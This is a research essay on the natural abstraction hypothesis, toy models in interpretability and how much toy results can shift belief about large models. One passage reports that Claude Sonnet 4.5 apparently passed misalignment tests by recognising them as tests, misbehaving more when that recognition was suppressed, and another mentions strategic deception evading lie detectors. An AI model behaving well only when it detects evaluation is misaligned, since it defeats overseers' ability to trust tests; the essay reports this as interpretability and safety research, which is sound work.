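Wentworth accepts that narrow systems with different goals may use different abstractions, but expects a system with general abilities to be able to use nearly all the natural ones. If highly capable systems with different goals still had different abstractions, that would count against the hypothesis. So would finding that systems use a continuum of blended abstractions.

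The essay also imagines two systems that differ only in their cameras. One sees in colour and forms a concept of blue, while the other sees in black and white and doesn't. Defenders of the hypothesis would attribute this difference to the cameras. The essay objects that if the hypothesis also requires similar surroundings, limits and goals, it claims little more than that identical systems form identical abstractions.

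Wentworth requires only a similar environment and enough general ability for a system to arrive at the same abstractions. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they built instruments that detect them and now use both concepts. Another commenter mentions deaf-blind people who understand speech by touching the speaker's face. These are good examples, but the reply needs a definition of ability that doesn't depend on which concepts a system uses. If a system counts as capable only once it uses the natural abstractions, no observation could refute the hypothesis.

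Being able to learn a concept is also different from using it. People can understand the dance honeybees use to tell one another where food is, but researchers took years to work it out, and few people ever think in those terms. Likewise, an AI system might be able to explain a human concept when asked but make its decisions using other concepts.

### Choices in the physics

Some critics argue that the world alone doesn't fix the summary even for the gas. To calculate its entropy, physicists divide the continuous range of possible positions and velocities into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't determine their size. A standard derivation also assumes that the molecules hardly interact, which is false for liquids. Temperature has no single microscopic basis either. In a gas it reflects the motion of molecules, but radiation, which contains no molecules, also has a temperature.

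Even so, the energy of an isolated gas stays constant. For a fixed amount of ideal gas, changing the size of the cells adds the same constant to the entropy of every state, so the differences between states don't change. And a concept seems more natural if it works for both gases and radiation.

The critics have a stronger point about theories at different scales. Physicists can treat light as rays or as waves. Ray theory fails at the bright lines sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool, where it predicts infinite brightness. Wave theory gives the right brightness, but physicists still use rays to explain where the lines are. A system that learned mainly from data at an unfamiliar scale might rely on concepts with no everyday counterpart. Today's models can't show whether this would happen, because most of their data come from human writing and human instruments.

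### One map, seven tasks

The dispute about goals can be tested on a world with known structure. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates, only strings such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which identify each city by an arbitrary number. The seven tasks included calculating distances, angles, compass directions and triangle areas, and determining whether two lines cross.

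Networks that each learned a single task arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a curved sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. Yet for most tasks, a linear map could recover the cities' coordinates from the activations, so the networks had much of the same information in different geometries.

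Networks that learned two or three tasks were more alike than networks that learned one, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA similarity rose to about 0.85 in the later layers Park examined, with little difference between two tasks and three. Wider networks can have inflated CKA scores, but that can't explain the rise because all the networks had the same design. When Park trained a network on all seven tasks, a map of the world appeared in its leading principal components.

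These results fit both sides of the dispute. Narrow goals produced different representations, as in the grid game, and broader goals made them more similar, as Wentworth expects and as Huh and colleagues suggested for large models. But every task in Park's world depended on the coordinates, so the world had one obvious summary by design. The experiment doesn't show what happens when different tasks depend on different aspects of a world.

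Park then tested whether the seven-task network would add new places to its map, by training it further on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Training on the cities' angles let the network use them in the other tasks too, but training on their distances didn't. Adding distance questions to another task often gave worse results than training on that task alone, and made the errors in the cities' decoded positions almost ten times as large. Another network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it correctly, so the location didn't cause these failures.

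Convergence during initial training may therefore be weak evidence about what a system learns later. These networks are small, but a superhuman system that keeps learning could represent what it learned first in a familiar form and its later discoveries in a different one.

### When similar predictions imply similar models

The translation theorem for natural latents assumes that two observers make exactly the same predictions, but real systems agree only approximately. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) investigates whether systems that make nearly the same predictions must have similar models of the world.

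Cifuentes represents such a model as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs. One example alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while the action is "continue" and stays in its current state when the action is "stay". It needs only two states, but a machine with four states can behave identically, and merging those states in pairs gives the two-state machine.

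Cifuentes calls a merger that almost works an ε-reduction. For every state and action, the larger machine's probabilities for the next state and output, after merging, may differ from the smaller machine's by at most ε. If all machines with similar behaviour reduce to one common machine with a small error, they share a structure. Whether they do depends on the kind of machine:

- **Unrestricted transducers** need not share any structure. Cifuentes found a simple behaviour whose implementations don't all reduce to any common machine with an error below 1/2, even if their predictions are identical.
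- **Linear transducers** store their state as a vector and update it with linear maps. If a behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest machines for all sufficiently similar behaviours reduce to a common one. The error is at most 2Γε, where ε is now the difference in predictions and Γ is a constant that depends on the behaviour.
- **Predictive transducers** have states that contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs provide. They share a structure only under a strict definition of similar behaviour.

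Two coin-flipping machines show why the strict definition is necessary. One flips a fair coin forever. The other does the same unless its first 20 flips are all heads, after which it produces only heads. This happens about once in a million runs, so the two machines' predictions are almost identical overall. But the second machine has a state in which heads is certain, while the first always gives heads a probability of 1/2. To rule out such cases, Cifuentes compares predictions after every possible history, however rare. Two machines share a structure if their predictions always differ by less than half the smallest difference between any two states of the target machine.

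Two AI systems could therefore agree on almost all ordinary text and still have different concepts for rare situations. KataGo's mistake about looped groups in Go was a failure of this kind.

The theorems are also more informative about two similar AI systems than about an AI system and a person, because they cover behaviours that are close to each other, and a superhuman system by definition makes some predictions much better than we do. They apply to neural networks only if the networks contain the kind of transducer they describe. The belief-state experiments are some evidence that networks contain predictive transducers, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear ones.

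### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, sketched how understandable models might be at different levels of ability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) made the sketch widely known. In the sketch, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions" because they can't express the right concepts, so they use messy substitutes. Around human level the abstractions become crisp, and beyond it they become increasingly alien.

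In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah said the curve came from a talk in about 2017 and was only "a vague intuition". The evidence was informal and came from image recognition. A network without hidden layers that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Larger networks for the same task are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, is clearer, and the later InceptionV1 is clearer still.

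Olah lists several other explanations for this pattern. The small networks may have memorised quirks of easy datasets, they may have more features in superposition, or the pattern may be specific to vision. Language models don't seem to follow it. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

The curve is a conjecture, and its last part has the least support. None of the networks on Olah's list was generally superhuman, and the evidence from chess and mathematics includes both familiar concepts and new ones that people could learn. The curve also describes how hard a model is for people to interpret, which depends on both which concepts the model has and how it stores them. If superposition explains the valley, the confusing networks might have stored ordinary concepts in overlapping directions.

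### From electrons to effort

Wentworth guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. In his own comment, Yudkowsky expects some overlap between human and AI concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, less for concepts about possible actions, and least for concepts that involve the AI's own workings. For example, a system without anything like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand".

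The gas argument supports roughly this order, because it works best for conserved quantities and for patterns that recur many times in the world. Electrons are alike everywhere, and millions of trees of one species carry nearly the same DNA. Concepts about actions depend partly on who is acting. For example, a door handle is an obvious category for a creature with hands, but it may be of little use to a machine that opens doors by radio.

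Concepts tied to human minds are harder cases. A commenter on *The Plan* suggests that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural for people but less so for AI systems. A system that deals with people has to predict them, and love affects what they do, so the system may need a concept of love. But that concept could predict behaviour well and still not extend to new cases as ours does, for example to whether an artificial companion can love someone. Some concepts, such as accuracy, also don't depend on information that survives. An old chronicle's account of a battle may be accurate even if no other trace of the battle remains.

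Even for energy and electrons, the argument is about which information a system keeps, not how the system stores that information. Wentworth lists which representations are natural as an unsolved problem, along with the general form of high-level laws. The conditions for natural latents can sometimes pick out separate parts, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit, which gives the factoring result a little support. But the gas example doesn't imply that a superhuman system would store beliefs about separate processes in directions at right angles to each other, or arrange them in the triangle that Shai and colleagues found.

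## Which toy results count as evidence, and how much

Elhage and colleagues' conclusion about superposition held for natural word statistics, but their conclusion about regular polytopes failed for strongly correlated words. Both conclusions came from the same networks and the same kind of data, so the value of a toy result depends partly on the kind of claim drawn from it.

### Five kinds of claim

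The table lists the premises each kind of claim needs before it applies to a system more capable than people. The range premise is not needed for a large model that already exists.

| Claim | Example | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: networks can do this | Five features in two dimensions | None, until someone adds that the target does it too |
| Counterexample: a universal claim is false | Networks of one design that learned different group representations | None, if the universal claim covers toy worlds |
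| Preference: one theory fits better than its rival | Factored beliefs over joint ones | All four |
| Quantitative law: a formula with numbers | Final parallelism as a function of noise in the data | All four, for the numbers as well as the trend |
| Mechanism with stated conditions | Months on a circle if co-occurrence depends only on the interval and room is limited | Measurement, learner and range; researchers can check the data condition directly |

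An existence proof can only remove an objection. The toy model of superposition, for example, refutes the claim that a network can represent only as many features as it has dimensions. *Case Study* rates superposition as structurally plausible in toy models, partly because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large model therefore also has room for many more features than dimensions, but toy networks alone can't show whether it uses that room.

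Physicists have had some success with numbers from toy models. Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* gives the example of the Ising model, in which each atom is a small magnet that interacts only with its neighbours. This simple model explains why a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature, and for some materials it predicts that temperature. Numbers from toy networks rarely transfer so directly. The factoring networks used about 11 dimensions because their world had five processes, and nobody expects to find 11 in a frontier model. But the rule that the dimensions for separate parts of a world add up instead of multiplying might carry over.

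A mechanism with stated conditions is the most useful of the five, because researchers can measure what the theory assumes about the data, such as the co-occurrence counts for the months. If a family of words fails the condition, the theory doesn't cover it, and researchers know not to extend the toy result to those words. The main risk is that the list of conditions is incomplete. For example, the circle in the artificial calendar also depends on the size of the network, which researchers would have missed if they had checked only co-occurrence counts.

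### What a counterexample refutes

The group-arithmetic networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained are a counterexample to the claim that all networks of one design learn the same features. The artificial task doesn't weaken the counterexample, because the claim covers networks trained on any task.

In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) limits the hypothesis to "our physical world". The claim is that a short summary of a system there contains everything about the system that matters far away. Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that such summaries clearly don't exist in every mathematical structure. A toy world without them, such as a random function from a million bits to one bit, is therefore not a counterexample to the hypothesis.

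They do give a counterexample to a different idea, that redundancy alone is enough to identify the right abstractions. Suppose two particles are either both on the left or both on the right. Either one's position reveals the side, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In that description only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Which information counts as redundant therefore depends on the choice of variables.

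Wentworth replied that physics supplies the right variables. He argued that things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of distant places. The critics answered that a centre of mass seems a very reasonable way to describe many particles. The counterexample settles the mathematical point, but the dispute about physics remains open.

If we narrow a theory's scope to exclude its failures in artificial worlds, because those worlds lack the structure of the physical one, then its successes in similar worlds can't count for much either. Someone who dismisses the group-arithmetic networks as unphysical should be just as reluctant to cite five artificial processes as support.

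The precision of the claim being tested also matters. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that one counterexample disproves a formal claim, while a critic of an informal claim has to refute every version of it that someone might have meant.

### Failures in small models

If a small network forms an abstraction, then at least one combination of design, data and training produces it. A small network's failure to form an abstraction is only weak evidence about a large network, because a different learning rate, longer training or more parameters might still have worked.

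*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers failed for one language model with 135 million parameters. It appropriately cautions that the method might work for another model of the same size or with different rewards. Each training stage was also run only once, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from chance.

We have reason to expect some failures at any model size. A comment on *The Plan* mentions the subset parity problem, in which a network must learn whether an odd number of certain bits in a string are 1, without being told which bits count. A guess that includes all but one of the right bits does no better than chance, so the gradient doesn't indicate that the guess is close. The number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits that count, and adding parameters doesn't make the gradient more informative.

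When interpretability tools fail on small networks, the failure is stronger evidence than a success would be, as it is on planted data, because small networks are easier to interpret. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers, but did not fully understand it.

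The researchers could describe what five of the trained network's 16 neurons do, but most of the others had too many strong connections to interpret. They also built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy. This shows that the method they had in mind can work, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one.

### How far one verdict can shift the odds

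Toy-world researchers usually want to know which of two theories to prefer, so it helps to calculate how strongly a toy result can favor one over the other. The calculation below is a simple one for toy worlds and doesn't come from any of the studies above.

Let s be the probability that the toy world and the target system share whatever determines whether theory A or theory B is correct. If they share it, a flawless toy test favours the theory that is correct for the target. If they don't, we assume the test is equally likely to favour either theory. Now suppose the test favours A.

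- If A is true of the target, the chance of this verdict is s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.
- If B is true of the target, only a misleading coin flip can produce it, and the chance is (1 − s)/2.

By Bayes' rule, the verdict multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of these chances:

(1 + s) / (1 − s).

The table shows this limit for three values of s, and how it affects the probability of A for someone who started at 50% or 10%.

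| s | Odds multiply by at most | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 95% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |

These figures assume that the toy experiment never gives a wrong result. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the multiplier at s = 0.5 falls from 3 to 2.3. Raising s to 0.7 with the same error rate increases the multiplier to 3.5. An experimenter with a fairly reliable toy test therefore gains more from making the toy world more like the target than from eliminating the remaining errors.

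An irrelevant toy world may also be biased towards one answer. For example, a world made of separate processes could favour factoring whatever large models do. Suppose s is 0.5 and an irrelevant toy world would favour A 90% of the time. A verdict for A then multiplies the odds of A by only 2.1, while a verdict for B multiplies the odds of B by 11. A result that goes against what the toy world's design favours is therefore much stronger evidence than one that agrees with it. This is why it was informative that the factoring networks started out factored even when heavy noise made the factored form less accurate.

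Nobody can measure s exactly without already knowing the answer for the target, which is the extrapolator's circle again, but a track record would give a rough estimate. If a share f of past flawless toy verdicts held in their targets, then f = (1 + s)/2 and the limit is f/(1 − f). For example, the 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people would imply an s of 0.72 and a limit of about six. Both figures are probably too high for toy worlds in general, because researchers choose promising results to test in the target.

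### Repeating a test and varying it

Bovens and Hartmann analysed a more general problem in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, in which an instrument is either fully reliable or gives random readings. If the hypothesis determines the correct reading, and a random reading is positive half the time, a single positive reading multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by the factor given by the same formula, where s is the chance that the instrument is reliable.

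Their results differ for repeated tests. An unreliable instrument in their model flips a new coin every time, so it would soon contradict itself. A run of n positive readings multiplies the odds by

1 + 2ⁿs / (1 − s),

which is 33 for five readings at s = 0.5.

A flaw in a toy world, such as lacking the correlations of natural text, is the same in every run. The coin is therefore tossed only once, when the experimenter designs the world, and a hundred random seeds all give the same result. The chance of a hundred verdicts for A is still (1 + s)/2 if A is true of the target and (1 − s)/2 if B is, so at s = 0.5 the limit stays at 3. More seeds only make us more certain of what happens in the toy world.

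Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, examined sources that are systematically biased rather than random, which is closer to the case of a toy world. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, varied sources can lose their advantage over repeated use of one source, but they regain it when sources are systematically biased. Claveau also found that more independence doesn't always strengthen confirmation when sources are only partly independent.

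Separate studies can also fail to provide independent evidence if they train their models the same way. To test interpretability tools, researchers often train an unwanted behaviour into a language model, typically by fine-tuning a finished one, and check whether a tool can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily tools can interpret such models depends strongly on the training method. Twenty successes on models that all had the same kind of fine-tuning may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

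Researchers can raise the limit by varying the factor they suspect the toy world gets wrong. Suppose s is 0.5, meaning there is a 50% chance that the toy world lacks the deciding cause. Of these 50 percentage points, 40 come from the worry that the planted features are independent while natural ones are correlated. If the researchers plant correlations as strong as those in natural text and run the test again, the chance that the new toy world lacks the deciding cause is 10%, so its result can multiply the odds by up to 19. If the result differs from the original one, they also learn that correlations matter. Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment worked this way.

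Two toy worlds with unrelated flaws are also stronger evidence than one if they agree. We can then multiply their multipliers, so two limits of 3 become a limit of 9. But this doesn't apply when both teams use small transformers and independent features, because their toy worlds share those flaws.

Liu recommends the same gradual approach as Guala and Mittone, and adds that researchers can simplify the network and the data separately. One student wanted to explain something an image generator did with CIFAR-10 pictures. The student reproduced the effect in a very simple network with two-dimensional data, but couldn't tell whether it had the same cause. Liu suggested keeping the complex network and reducing the data to ten pictures, one from each class. If an effect disappears, the data premise is in doubt when only the data changed, and the learner premise is in doubt when only the network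 changed.

### Physical systems, current models or tiny networks

Researchers disagree about where to look for evidence. They differ in how much they expect a test system to share with the systems they care about, and in how well they think they can measure the answer.

In 2021 Wentworth planned to calculate the abstractions in reasonably realistic simulations, train models on those simulations and see which abstractions the models learned. The aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment. According to *The Plan*, Wentworth now prefers two other sources of feedback. One is ordinary physical systems, such as a gas, where the mathematics should show which summaries are natural. The other is networks trained on images or video of the physical world. Researchers would compare several network designs and datasets and look for regularities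 in how the networks represent their inputs.

This largely avoids the data premise, since the data come from the world the hypothesis is about. But there is no answer key, because nobody has a list of the natural abstractions in a video. Wentworth hopes to learn how networks represent structure in general without first knowing what the structure is. A commenter objects that the theory generalises from too few examples and groups very different things together, such as one particular rigid object and the concept of a tree. They would rather study many particular words and concepts first and generalise slowly.

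Chan, Lang and Jenner made a related complaint in 2023, that there had been no major tests of the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth describes the hypothesis as mainly empirical, and three times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks share abstractions.

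Wentworth replied that the aim was to find the right theory quickly, not to produce results that are easy to defend. He said that there had been some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that the details still open were those where it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. This is a fair point about the measurement premise, but it is also a reason to run toy experiments, where researchers can test their measurements against a known answer. The critics agreed that speed was the right goal and thought more precise claims would help reach it. One of them later wrote that they stood by the critique and had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions less than before, partly because other research directions had attracted attention.

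Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from toy models in 2025. It had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now works mostly on safety-relevant problems in current models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's Neel Nanda argues for proxy tasks, tests that researchers can run today as stand-ins for goals they can't test yet.

The DeepMind team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team contrasts such work with its own 2024 research on sparse autoencoders, which mostly measured how well they reconstructed activations. The team learned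 more once it tried the autoencoders on tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

The team doesn't rule out toy models, but expects projects that use them to make a stronger case for their relevance. It also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could pass a test but miss strategic deception. Some proxies address the range premise directly. For example, researchers could imitate work on a superhuman system whose answers nobody can judge by agreeing not to read a current model's answers and showing them only to a weaker model.

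Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that knowing why a method works helps people predict when it will stop working, which matters if future systems differ greatly from current ones. Progress is also measurable. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, although they had to train new models that are easier to interpret. This method can't scale to frontier models, but Gao expects fully understanding a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to approach GPT-2.

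One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind, and a complete answer to any question about it would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. ARC takes the goal of full understanding seriously but thinks its supporters have spent too little time on slightly complex networks. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a method for fully understanding those models should first be able to handle a network with 432 parameters.

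Gao and DeepMind's team disagree mainly about the range premise. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, while Gao expects highly capable AI to look very different. If the team is right, tests on current models have a high s. But these tests also have more measurement error, because they usually lack an answer key. At s = 0.9, a test that is wrong 30% of the time multiplies the odds by 2.1, which is less than the limit of 3 for a flawless toy test at s = 0.5. If the error rate falls to 10%, the multiplier rises to 6.1. Toy worlds with known answers can help researchers reduce that error rate, as Chanin's check of the autoencoder benchmarks did.

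### What to state in advance

Someone who wants others to test a toy verdict on a large model should state the following before anyone examines that model:

1. The level of description at which the claim should hold, for example the same information, the same neighbours or the same geometry.
2. The score that each theory predicts, how to compute it in a large model, and a baseline such as shuffled labels.
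3. The conditions that the data have to meet, in a form that researchers can check in the text alone.
4. The model sizes and stages of training to which the claim applies.
5. The factor most likely to overturn the verdict, and what happened in the toy world when the experimenters varied it.
6. The result that would count as a failure.

For the factoring verdict, researchers could use texts in French or English about cooking or sport, chosen so that language and topic are independent. They would average the model's activations over each of the four combinations and compute

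I = m(French, cooking) − m(French, sport) − m(English, cooking) + m(English, sport),

where m is the average for a combination. If the model stores language and topic separately, the contributions cancel and I is zero. If it gives each of the four combinations its own perpendicular direction of equal length, I is as long as the corresponding difference for language,

L = m(French, cooking) + m(French, sport) − m(English, cooking) − m(English, sport).

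Checking whether the language and topic directions are at right angles would not be enough, because they are at right angles in this joint form too.

Natural text will probably give a result between the two extremes, since French articles about cooking differ from English ones in more than language. The researchers would so have to choose a threshold before running the test. They might require I to be less than a fifth as long as L for at least 15 of 20 pairs of variables, in every model above a billion parameters and throughout the second half of training. If only ten pairs passed, the prediction would fail, even if the same test had worked perfectly in the toy world.
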